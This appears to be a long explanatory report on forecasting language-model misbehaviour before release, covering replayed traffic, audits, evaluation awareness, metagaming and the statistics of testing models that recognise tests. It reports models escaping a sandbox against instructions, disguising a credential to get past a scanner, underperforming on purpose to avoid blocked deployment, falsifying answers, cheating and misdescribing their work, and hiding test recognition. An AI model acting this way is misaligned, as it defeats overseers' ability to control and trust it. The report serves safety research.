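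Before a release, a developer can look for environmental errors by replaying the current model on its own conversations and comparing the result with that model's known rates. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 and found a median error of a factor of 1.5, according to its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol (the safety report accompanying that release). Such a check would miss an error that affects only the new model. OpenAI had also changed its replay software so much that it could no longer fairly compare its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened.

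Errors from traffic are harder to check because the new model's conversations do not exist yet. For the typical category, rates varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next, partly because of updates to the models' standing instructions. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones would have been better.

### How much the source of the conversations matters

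Outside testers have no access to ChatGPT's logs, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users had agreed to share these conversations in return for free use of older models. Predictions from replaying 100,000 of them were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 64% of comparisons, replaying WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better.

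Replaying WildChat conversations works surprisingly well for ordinary conversation, given that the data is two or three years old. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that it even brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, though the models in the original chats had never done it. But prediction errors were about 37 times larger in six categories involving tools and longer tasks than in the rest. People in 2023 were not asking chatbots to do hours of software repair. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

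More WildChat conversations would not fix this. Sheahan and Carroll note that, by the rule of three, 100,000 of them give a 95% chance of seeing a misbehaviour that occurs in 0.003% of such conversations. A million would lower that rate to 0.0003%, but the result would still reflect how people used chatbots in 2023 and 2024.

### Looking for failures nobody has listed

The 20 categories cover only known misbehaviours. The researchers also used an automated audit to look for new ones, and predicted that any new type of misalignment would occur at a rate below about 0.003% in GPT-5.4's real conversations. That figure follows from the sample size.

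They assumed that the audit would find any type that appeared at least ten times in the roughly 700,000 conversations, and that there were at most ten new types. They wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any type above the threshold, which leaves 0.5% for each of the ten. If a type should appear λ times on average, the chance that it appears fewer than ten times is approximately

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ⁹/9!)

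This is 0.5% when λ is 20. A type with 20 expected cases in 700,000 conversations has a rate of 1 in 35,000.

The rule of three would give 1 in 233,000 for the same sample. Most of the difference comes from requiring ten sightings instead of one, and allowing for ten types raises the threshold by about another quarter. With a million conversations a day, a type just below the threshold would occur about 28 times daily.

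The audit found no new type of misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.4's conversations. How reassuring this is depends on whether ten appearances are enough for the audit to catch a behaviour. If it needed 50, the same calculation would put the threshold at 1 in 10,000. The only direct evidence that the audit can catch a new type is calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers found that their audit of replayed conversations would have caught it before release, but this was an easy case because calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most common misaligned behaviour in the study.

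A related experiment suggests how an audit could miss a type of misbehaviour nobody had thought of. OpenAI uses a monitor to grade its coding agents' misbehaviour from 0 to 4. For the GPT-5.5 system card, it imitated an unforeseen type by removing one category at a time from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still gave 95% of the grade-3 cases at least a 2, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3, and human reviewers mainly read cases graded 3 or 4.

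The 0.003% threshold is also specific to the check after release. A replay of 200,000 conversations before release, judged by the same standard, could rule out only new types that occur more often than about 1 in 10,000.

### Whether the model can tell

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so the researchers measured how often it recognises replayed conversations as tests. They gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and had it label each one as real use or a test. It labelled 98.9 to 100% of the records in each group of traditional tests as tests. It also labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests, often because users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. It labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, according to OpenAI.

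The traditional tests ranged from mathematics problems to scenarios designed to elicit scheming, and many had an obvious format, such as an exam question or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Replayed conversations looked slightly more real than real ones. A reply in a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* attributed a similar gap in the models' reasoning to tool errors and other surprises, which can prompt a model to reason about whether it is in a test.

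The researchers also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2 to 26.8% of records from the two groups of alignment tests. A broader measure counted any reasoning about graders or monitors, which appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 62 to 76% of the test records. On all three measures, the rates in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones.

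These results describe what the model noticed when asked a general question and what it wrote in its reasoning. They don't rule out a model learning to spot a particular sign of a replay, such as earlier replies in a style that isn't its own.

### Agents and simulated tools

Coding agents are harder to replay. One task may involve hundreds of commands that read files, change them or contact other computers, and the files have changed by the time of the replay. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to prevent.

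The researchers used another language model to simulate the tools. They gave this simulator the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services. Then they showed a language model judge the real ending of a task beside a simulated one. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra material, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

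Later models have not matched that. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a stronger judge picked the simulated ending 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning included the possibility that it was in a test in 9.6% of replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from several models, so some of the difference may come from how Astra usually reasons and not from the replay. Comparing the replay with Astra's own real coding work would help to separate the two. OpenAI found almost no difference between real and replayed traffic on the broader measure, which counts any reasoning about grading or monitoring.

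The Astra replay covered 54,218 coding tasks from inside OpenAI. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour (grade 3 or above) 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference was slightly larger among tasks in which neither model mentioned a test. No task reached grade 4, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the rate of such actions is below about 1 in 18,000 tasks, assuming the monitor would recognise one. This bound applies to the kind of work OpenAI's staff gave to earlier models, and the company does not treat the results as a direct measure of safety for outside customers.

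One earlier forecast for coding agents was checked against real use. Replay indicated that serious misbehavior would be more frequent with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when its staff used the model. Some of the replayed tasks came from staff use of a nearly finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the traffic was more representative than it could be for a model that nobody had used.

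### Rare failures and missing reactions

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a replay of one million. A developer would have to replay about 200 million conversations to meet the audit's standard of ten sightings, with the same allowance for ten types.

OpenAI says its experiments could not measure misbehaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and it still uses adversarial tests for rarer dangers. The researchers suggest importance sampling for these dangers, but this works only if the developer knows roughly which conversations are risky.

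A replayed conversation also ends with the model's reply, so the grader never sees how the user would have reacted. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes a user who asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, and the model wrote code that deleted whole rows, a mistake that became clear only when the user ran the code and complained. In another conversation, the model ended eight replies in a row with the same needless offer, each harmless by itself. Sheahan found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models. This signal is available after release but not in a replay of one reply. However, in preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the researchers' estimates of how common the known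 misbehaviours were.

Another blind spot is that the same grader counts failures before and after release. If it never detects some kind of deception, the forecast and the measured rate of that deception will both be zero, however often it happens.

### A model that kept trying

New abilities also change what people ask a model to do. Old conversations contain the tasks that users thought the old model could handle. If that model could only work for ten minutes at a time, users wouldn't have given it a week-long task.

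OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model designed to work by itself for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, but during limited use by staff it misbehaved in ways the company's existing tests had not caught.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service, but it followed the contest's rules, which called for posting them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It was running in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to block outside access. After about an hour, it found a weakness in the sandbox and posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up at this point.

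In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected a login credential in its code and blocked it. The model then split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them when the program ran. It wrote in its reasoning that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

Persistence makes short tests misleading even if the model is no more likely to break a rule at each step. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 per step, a 20-step task has a 0.2% chance of containing a violation, and a 5,000-step task has a 39% chance. The real model was probably worse than this, because it looked for new ways around an obstacle after each failure. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering their instructions as a task went on.

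OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to keep track of its instructions, and added a monitor that follows each task from start to finish and can stop it. When the company reran a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access, and after several weeks reported no serious evasion of the safeguards. The account does not give the number of tasks run in those weeks, so readers cannot use it to calculate an upper bound on the rate of serious evasion.

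### The model and the system around it

The long-running model returned to use as part of a different system, with a monitor and more controls for the user. Tests of the model alone would have missed that difference. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, make this into a general argument. They write the behaviour of a deployed system as

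B = f(M, S, C)

M is the trained model. S is everything built around it, such as its standing instructions, memory and tools, and C is the context, including the users, their tasks and the people who supervise the work. Someone who knows only M cannot work out B unless S and C are fixed or do not affect B.

In one example, two hospitals use the same model to answer doctors' questions about drug interactions. One passes each question straight to the model. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, other medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. Only the second hospital's system will detect that a crucial fact about the patient is missing, and testing the model alone cannot reveal this difference.

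OpenAI's split between errors of environment and errors of traffic fits this formula closely, since the environment is part of S and the traffic is part of C. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, M and the users' messages were the same, but the software around the model made some rates badly wrong.

The same safeguard can also affect two models differently. Vishwarupe and colleagues gave three leading models a prompt that told them to help users check their answers. One model's score for doing this rose to the maximum, while another's did not change. The Astra system card reports a similar result on difficult simulated office tasks. Instructions about when to ask the user for approval cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. GPT-5.6 Luna, a sister model of Sol, did slightly worse than Sol without the instructions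 and slightly better with them. If these small differences are real, a customer who chose between Sol and Luna based on tests without the instructions might have picked the wrong one.

Tests of a model are still useful despite this argument. Astra did better than the other models with and without the instructions, and replays of WildChat's outdated traffic still ranked models in roughly the right order for most misbehaviours. Results for a model carry over when the differences between models are large compared with the effects of S and C. A bound of 1 in 100,000 is more fragile, because a small change in either S or C could add more failures than the bound allows.

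Common tests rarely measure the system. Vishwarupe and colleagues examined 16 benchmarks used to assess alignment, and none scored whether a model's answer helps the user check it. Replay comes closer to the deployed system because it can include the real instructions, tools and user messages. But it still has to use C from the previous model, and S changes if the developer edits the instructions or adds a tool after the replay.

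## Models that behave differently when they notice a test

Models were about as suspicious of the replayed chats in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* as of real ones, but later models may be more suspicious. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026), a scenario that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next.

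Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that notices a test doesn't always say so or act on it. Suppose an agent finds somebody else's password while repairing a program. It might guess that a tester planted the password, leave it alone for that reason, and write nothing about this in its reasoning. It might write that the situation looks like a test and use the password anyway. Or it might suspect a test and leave the password alone, as it would have done anyway. Passing the test is misleading only if the agent held back because it thought it was being tested.

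*A Framework for Eval Awareness* points out that even a model that doesn't notice a test can behave differently in its eventual job, because the test does not match that job.

### How well models recognise tests

Needham and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. Two human reviewers scored 0.996 on the agent transcripts. On chats, the best models scored 0.71 to 0.77 and the humans scored 0.81. The models used formatting and made-up web pages as clues, and some named the benchmark a transcript came from, but they also answered "test" too often.

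Those scores measure what a model can do when asked. The question itself can make a model suspicious, so the scores don't show how often it would suspect a test unprompted. They are also from 2025, and later models appear to be more aware of tests. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, found several Chinese models that also recognised safety tests and adjusted their behaviour.

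### Guessing the purpose of a test

In November 2026, two OpenAI researchers found that all six models they studied behaved worse in a test than in real use. The usual fear is that a model will behave better in a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond when they come across a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. They compared the models' decisions in a test of heeding warnings with similar decisions in real use.

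The news site Infobae reports that the gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points and that the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. If a model with the largest gap heeded 90% of warnings in real use, it would heed only 52.6% in the test, and the test would make failures look nearly five times as common as they are.

The models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested in 57.0 to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6 to 23.5% of the real ones, depending on the model. Their overall success rate was 46.1%, but it depended heavily on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting prompt injection.

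In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a file or web page to hijack an agent that reads it. A well-behaved agent ignores such instructions. If an agent finds a note telling it not to run a script and thinks the note is a prompt injection, it may run the script because it believes that is the safe response.

These percentages alone do not show that the guesses caused the failures, because an unconvincing warning might make a model more likely both to suspect prompt injection and to ignore the warning. Hsu and Arnesen therefore varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Naming the evaluation's correct purpose raised the success rate substantially, and naming the wrong purpose lowered it substantially.

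Even the models that guessed correctly failed 38.7% of the time, so wrong guesses can't explain every failure. Some of the gap may also come from differences between the two sets of cases. The researchers matched them only approximately, and a warning in a real project may be clearer, or easier to obey, than one in a test. They also caution that six models are a small sample. OpenAI later noted that models that scored better in the test tended to do better in real use, so the test still gave some information about their relative safety.

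Results from a different kind of test also suggest that a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined how Qwen3-32B responded to FORTRESS, a set of risky requests. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that the user was testing its boundaries. A count of how often a model mentions a test would combine these two kinds of reasoning, even though they accompany very different behaviour.

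### One added line

A few days after Hsu and Arnesen's study, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported the more familiar pattern, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 behaving better when told it was being tested. The small experiment used a honeypot, a task that tempts the model with an illegitimate shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

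For Fable 5.2, cheating would have looked about five times rarer in the version with the added line than in the version without it. The result for Fable 5.1 is harder to interpret, because a small effect takes many runs to detect. With 100 runs of each version, for example, a fall from 57% to 53% could reflect anything from a true fall of 18 points to a true rise of 10. Detecting a four-point fall reliably would take about 2,400 runs of each version. A drop from 34% to 7% would be very unlikely to arise by chance even with 100 runs of each.

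peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative. Because such runs are expensive, the comparison covers only one honeypot and one added line, chosen because it had seemed the most revealing in an earlier experiment. The line is also far more explicit than anything a model would normally see. The post originally had a title describing Fable 5.2 as very paranoid, which peralice changed after a reader's comment raised doubts.

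Other results in the post are a reason to distrust Fable 5.2's low cheating rate on honeypots. It cheated about 10% of the time across a honeypot benchmark, and almost never in most of the environments, while Claude Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time. But Fable 5.2 did cheat when peralice gave it a task with exploitable flaws from an ordinary programming benchmark. It also misdescribed some of its honeypot solutions, giving numbers slightly different from those in its code. Its explanations were so convincing that peralice at first suspected the grader's flags were false positives.

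The Fable result appears to conflict with that of Hsu and Arnesen, who found no significant effect when they told models that they were in an evaluation. The line in the Fable experiment is more specific because it identifies the agent's behaviour as what the benchmark measures, so it may have worked more like a statement of the test's purpose. This is only a possible explanation, since the models and tasks also differed.

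### Suppressing signs of recognition

Adding a line to a prompt changes the task as well as how the model interprets it. Researchers can instead alter the model's internal calculations without changing the task. They look for features, which are patterns in a model's activations that tend to accompany a particular subject, and weaken those that seem involved in recognising a test.

In 2025, Anthropic suppressed features inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were linked to noticing tests. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, one was associated with fake or suspicious content and another with rationalism and AI safety. Both grew stronger during training. With such features suppressed, the model mentioned a test in between 0 and 40% of cases, down from about 80%, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1 and 9%.

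Suppose the original 0% came from 300 clean tests. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1%. With the features suppressed, the same model failed up to 9% of the time. The 1% bound would be correct for the model while it could recognise most of its tests, but not after it lost that ability.

The experiment is also somewhat reassuring, because the model still behaved well at least 91% of the time. Most of its good behaviour did not depend on the signals Anthropic suppressed, unless it had other ways of recognising the tests.

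However, a feature that represents fake or suspicious content may have other functions, such as helping a model detect when a user is lying about a dangerous request. Suppressing it could make the model easier to fool and so increase its failures, even if the model had never behaved better because it detected a test. Weakening features can also disrupt a model more generally, so a fair comparison would suppress unrelated features by the same amount.

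OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about a set of rules against scheming before it acted. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that covert actions, in which the model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to the task, fell from 13% to 0.4%. To find out whether recognising tests contributed to the drop, the researchers edited the model's written reasoning. According to Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), covert actions became more common when they removed passages about being in a test and less common when they inserted such passages.

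OpenAI acknowledges that some of the improvement may therefore have been better behaviour only in tests, but how much is unclear. Longterm Wiki reports that o3 showed awareness of being tested in 2.3% of cases before the training and 4.5% after it. If these figures cover the same tests, the 2.2-point rise cannot explain most of the 12.6-point fall in covert actions unless o3 often noticed tests without mentioning them.

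### Reasoning about oversight

Models also reason about graders and monitors without deciding whether they are being tested. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen of Apollo Research and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI call this metagaming. The term comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to decide what to do in it. By their definition, a model is metagaming if it follows a user's instructions because a monitor might catch it breaking them, whether it is in training, in a test or in real use.

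One stage of o3's training rewarded success on difficult tasks and came before any safety training. During this stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. On tests of ability, the figure stayed at zero. The broader habit of reasoning about grading and oversight increased on both kinds of test. In one test, the habit became more common while the length of the reasoning barely changed, so longer reasoning was not the cause.

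The models were often wrong about what the grader wanted. In one test, a model fills in a private survey about the powers it would like to have, then has to give a copy to a safety board that could deny it those powers. As training went on, the model considered more and more theories about what would earn a reward, including a hidden check that compared the two sets of answers, but it falsified its answers about as often at the end as at the beginning.

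Safety training did not reliably remove the habit. In a test with an impossible coding task, it appeared in 62.1% of samples at the end of the first stage and 58.3% at the release of o3. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that a model can get through safety training by adjusting its guess about what the training rewards, without coming to care about the reasons behind the rules.

If that happens, the model's behaviour at work depends on whether it thinks anyone is watching. For instance, an agent handling sensitive data might conclude that nobody keeps records of its work and take a forbidden shortcut. In samples of recent traffic, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of internal Codex conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies. Hsu and Arnesen's far higher figures for real use come from moments when an agent has just met a warning or an obstacle, which probably give it more reason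 to wonder whether it is being tested. The two studies also used different measures.

### Deception, approval or confusion

The most worrying explanation for this is strategic deception, in which models behave well in tests to avoid retraining or restrictions. A test of o3 provides some evidence of strategic behaviour. The model learned that a high score would block its deployment, and it deliberately underperformed in 1.7% of samples before safety training and in 10.8% at release. During the first stage of training, signs of awareness increased only when the model had a reason to underperform, and not in a version where a low score would block deployment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya judge that the released model's behaviour was at least partly motivated by the consequences for its deployment or abilities.

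Deception does not explain Hsu and Arnesen's results well, because a model that wanted to appear safe would be unlikely to ignore more warnings in a safety test than at work. It might have misjudged what the testers wanted, but then the mistake explains the low score, whether or not the model is deceptive. The results do not rule out deception either, because a deceptive model would seldom advance its aims by ignoring a warning in somebody's code.

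Another possibility is that models do whatever they think will please the researchers or earn a good grade. They would then behave well if they thought the test rewarded honesty, and badly if they thought it rewarded results at any cost. Anthropic created an extreme case by training a version of Claude, nicknamed Hacker Opus, on faulty tasks that encouraged cheating. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that Hacker Opus was no worse than the normal Opus on alignment tasks unrelated to hacking or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But when Anthropic told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible, it did things it had otherwise refused to do.

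Models that have not had such training also misbehave in tests. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published results for five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *When Your Model Games Its Own Tests* (2026) gives cheating rates from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. If these models recognized that they were being tested, they still cheated. An attempt to score well could explain this more easily than an attempt to look trustworthy.

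Alternatively, the models may be confused about the task. A model might mistake a genuine warning for an attack, or treat a scenario as a puzzle in which nobody can get hurt. Fable 5.2 might have interpreted the task as allowing the shortcut until the added line suggested otherwise. That result fits all three explanations, since a deceptive model, an approval-seeking model and a confused model could each cheat less after reading the line.

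Testers can separate deception from a wish for approval only in a case where the two lead to different behaviour. They could give high scores a consequence that a deceptive model would want to avoid, as in the o3 test. A model that cared only about its score would still do its best. But a model that wanted approval might take the threat as a hint that the testers expected it to underperform. Testers could check for this by telling the model plainly that they want correct answers and seeing whether it still does badly.

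Confusion is easier to test for. Testers can explain what the warning means and who wrote it, then remove every sign of a grader. If the model had only misunderstood the warning, it should keep behaving well, because it still has the explanation. An improvement that disappears when the signs of a grader are removed suggests deception or approval-seeking.

The most direct evidence of deception would be a model that understands the rules but breaks them when it believes nobody is watching, to gain something it would give up if it thought it was being observed. To get this evidence, testers have to convince the model that the situation is real. They also have to make misbehaviour worthwhile, but an unusually good opportunity gives the model a reason to suspect a test.

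### When a model says nothing

Developers often estimate how often a model notices it is being tested by counting how often it mentions a test in its written reasoning. This count can fall because the model notices fewer tests or because it writes about them less. In a test of whether o3 would falsify records, safety training cut the share of samples with reasoning about oversight from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the rate of misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had only stopped writing about oversight.

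The same doubt arises when developers compare two models. *When Your Model Games Its Own Tests* reports that Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 mentioned tests less than GPT-5.5, and worried that the model might have learned to hide what it noticed. The review *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Mythos behaved as if it had recognised a test, but showed no sign of this in its reasoning. Kumari writes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic accepts its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

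A model's suspicion that it is being tested can influence its answer without appearing in its written reasoning, because that reasoning is not a complete record of its calculations. This can happen even if the model isn't hiding anything, just as a person can become more careful without thinking about why.

Researchers can look in a model's activations for signs that it recognises a test without saying so. They train a probe, a small program that learns to tell from the activations whether the input is a test, and apply it where the model hasn't mentioned being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* used probes after finding that most of the open models it surveyed almost never mentioned a test. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that distinguishes tests from real use. However, the probe may have learned something incidental, such as the length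 of the prompts, and the model may not use the information. To check whether it does, researchers can strengthen or weaken the pattern the probe found and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Another method is to run the same task with and without a sign that it is a test, as in the Fable experiment. A large change in behaviour shows that the sign matters, even if the model never mentions it. No change is weaker evidence, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

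Testers can make the problem worse by discarding tests that the model openly suspects. In Petri, a program that uses one model to audit another, the auditor can go back and try a different message, and often does when the audited model shows that it suspects a test. Suppose a model recognises 80 of 100 tests and says so in 40 of them. If the testers discard those 40, the model still recognised 40 of the remaining 60, or two thirds, but said so in none of them.

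Training a model not to mention tests would have a similar effect. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that penalising such reasoning, or whatever a probe detects, may only make the model better at escaping detection. Instead, while models still write about oversight, the two researchers are using that writing to check whether new detection methods work.

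## How many tests a test-recognising model would require

A developer who cannot tell which tests a model has recognised can still calculate how many tests to run so that enough go unrecognised. The calculations below are original illustrations based on a hypothetical deceptive model, not published results.

Suppose the model misbehaves with probability q when it believes an interaction is real, and never when it believes it is in a test. It recognises a share d of tests, and it mistakes a share f of real interactions for tests. It can fail a test only if it doesn't recognise the test, so its two failure rates are

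in tests: (1 − d)q

in real use: (1 − f)q

After n clean tests, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/n on the first rate. Dividing this by 1 − d gives a bound on q, and multiplying the result by 1 − f gives a bound on the failure rate in real use. To bring that bound down to a tolerable rate e, the developer needs

n = 3(1 − f) / (e(1 − d))

A test-recognising model would require the usual 3/e tests multiplied by the recognition ratio, (1 − f)/(1 − d). This ratio is the rate at which the model recognises real use as real, divided by the rate at which it mistakes tests for real use.

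If d is 0.989 and f is 0.054, the ratio is 86. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 then takes about 258,000 clean tests instead of the usual 3,000. Only the 2,800 or so that the model fails to recognise provide any evidence. A developer who stops at 3,000 has about 33 useful tests and can only bound the failure rate at 8.6%. At a million conversations a day, that allows up to 86,000 failures, compared with the 1,000 the developer expects.

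The table shows how the result changes with d when f stays at 5.4%.

| Share of tests recognised (d) | Clean tests needed to rule out 1 in 1,000 | Upper bound after 3,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,838 | 0.09% |
| 50% | 5,676 | 0.19% |
| 90% | 28,380 | 0.95% |
| 98.9% | 258,000 | 8.6% |
| 99.9% | 2.8 million | 95% |
| 100% | No number is enough | None |

When d is 99.9%, the 3,000 tests give little assurance. A model that misbehaved every time it believed an interaction was real would have a failure rate of 95% in use, but a 5% chance of passing them all. When d is 100%, the model passes any number of tests. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves this in a more general setting. The Alignment Research Center expects even a very perceptive deceptive model to misjudge an occasional test, which would keep d just below 100%.

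Testers may instead want to know how long it would take to catch a particular model. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers misbehaviour that each test sets off with probability ε, and shows that

ln(1/η) / ε

tests are enough to see it at least once with probability 1 − η. For a 95% chance of success, this is the rule of three again. In the hypothetical model, ε is (1 − d)q. If q is 0.01 and d is 0.989, testers need about 27,000 tests, compared with 300 if the model recognised none of them.

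Better statistics can't make up for too few tests. Srivastava also proves a lower limit on the error of any method that estimates the real failure rate from the test results alone. After 1,500 tests, any such method will have an average error of about 0.2 percentage points or more, either for this model, whose real failure rate is about 0.95%, or for an honest one.

### Where the recognition rates come from

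The figures of 98.9% and 5.4% come from the replay experiments in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Researchers directly asked a model to detect tests, and no one has shown that this model deceives. It read each record after the work had ended, whereas a deceptive model has to decide partway through whether it is being tested.

But 98.9% was the lowest figure for any group of traditional tests. The highest was 100%, for which the formula gives no number.

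*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that asking a model directly whether it is being tested probably gives close to an upper limit on its evaluation awareness, and that its unprompted remarks about being tested give a lower limit. GPT-5.2 made such remarks in up to 26.8% of alignment tests and 0.018% of real conversations. These figures give a recognition ratio of only 1.4, so the developer needs about 4,100 tests. The number of tests needed for the same model therefore differs by a factor of more than 60, depending on how researchers measure its awareness.

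### From clean tests to a probability

A developer may also want to know how likely it is that the model is deceptive. Suppose the prior is 5%, d is 0.99 and q is 0.01. A deceptive model then fails one test in 10,000, and its chance of passing 10,000 tests is about 37%. If an honest model always passes, the posterior is

(0.05 × 0.37) / (0.05 × 0.37 + 0.95) ≈ 1.9%

It takes about 16,500 clean tests to bring the probability that the model is misaligned down to 1%, and about 39,600 to bring it down to 0.1%. If the model recognised no tests, 300 would bring the probability down to 0.26%, but it would stay at 5% after any number of tests if the model recognised them all.

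*Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, uses the Bayes factor, which here is how many times likelier a clean record is from an honest model than from a deceptive one. The 10,000 clean tests above have a Bayes factor of 2.7. In an example from Redwood, a developer starts with a 20% prior that the model is deceptive and wants about a 1% chance of releasing a deceptive model. This requires a Bayes factor of about 20, or 30,000 clean tests with the same d and q.

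Redwood thinks a search for misbehaviour might achieve a factor of 2, but even a factor of 10 would be very hard. It mainly doubts the assumptions. If there is a 10% chance that the whole method gives the wrong answer, the factor is only 9.

Honest models also fail by accident, and a few deliberate failures hardly change the total, so testers have to judge whether any were deliberate. Redwood's example is a security hole in code written by a model, which could be sabotage or an ordinary bug.

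### Tests that share a cue

The 1.9% also depends on the model judging each test separately. If all 10,000 tests have the same format, the model may recognise either all of them or none. Suppose there is a 99% chance that it will recognise the format. It still has a 99% chance of recognising any given test, but it now also has a 99% chance of recognising all of them, which would make the run uninformative. A clean run then lowers the probability of deception only from 5% to 4.95%, and another million tests in the same format would not lower it further.

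Dividing the tests among unrelated formats helps, even if the model has a 99% chance of knowing each one.

| How the developer divides 10,000 tests | Probability of deception after a clean run |
|---|---|
| One format | 4.95% |
| 20 formats, 500 tests each | 4.1% |
| 100 formats, 100 tests each | 2.7% |
| 1,000 formats, ten tests each | 2.0% |
| 10,000 formats | 1.9% |

The developer can't tell from a clean record which row applies. Counting topics isn't enough either, since tests about banking and medicine may share a cue if the same model wrote both.

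Redwood Research describes two other ways for a cue to spread through a whole suite. If developers ask the model under test to write the test inputs, a deceptive model could plant cues in them. And if developers have trained the model to behave well on artificial inputs, it may have learned to be more careful whenever an input looks artificial.

### Rare misbehaviour and single opportunities

A deceptive model could also misbehave less often. The bound from the recognition formula would still hold, since it applies for any constant q, but the deception would be harder to detect. Suppose q is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100. The model mistakes about 100 of 10,000 tests for real conversations, so the tests have only a 1% chance of catching it, and a clean run leaves the probability of deception at about 4.95%. With a million real conversations a day, the model would recognise about 946,000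 as real and misbehave in about 95 of them.

Redwood notes that this strategy requires many opportunities. If a model acts on only one in 10,000 chances to cause a catastrophe and will have only five such chances, it will almost certainly never cause one.

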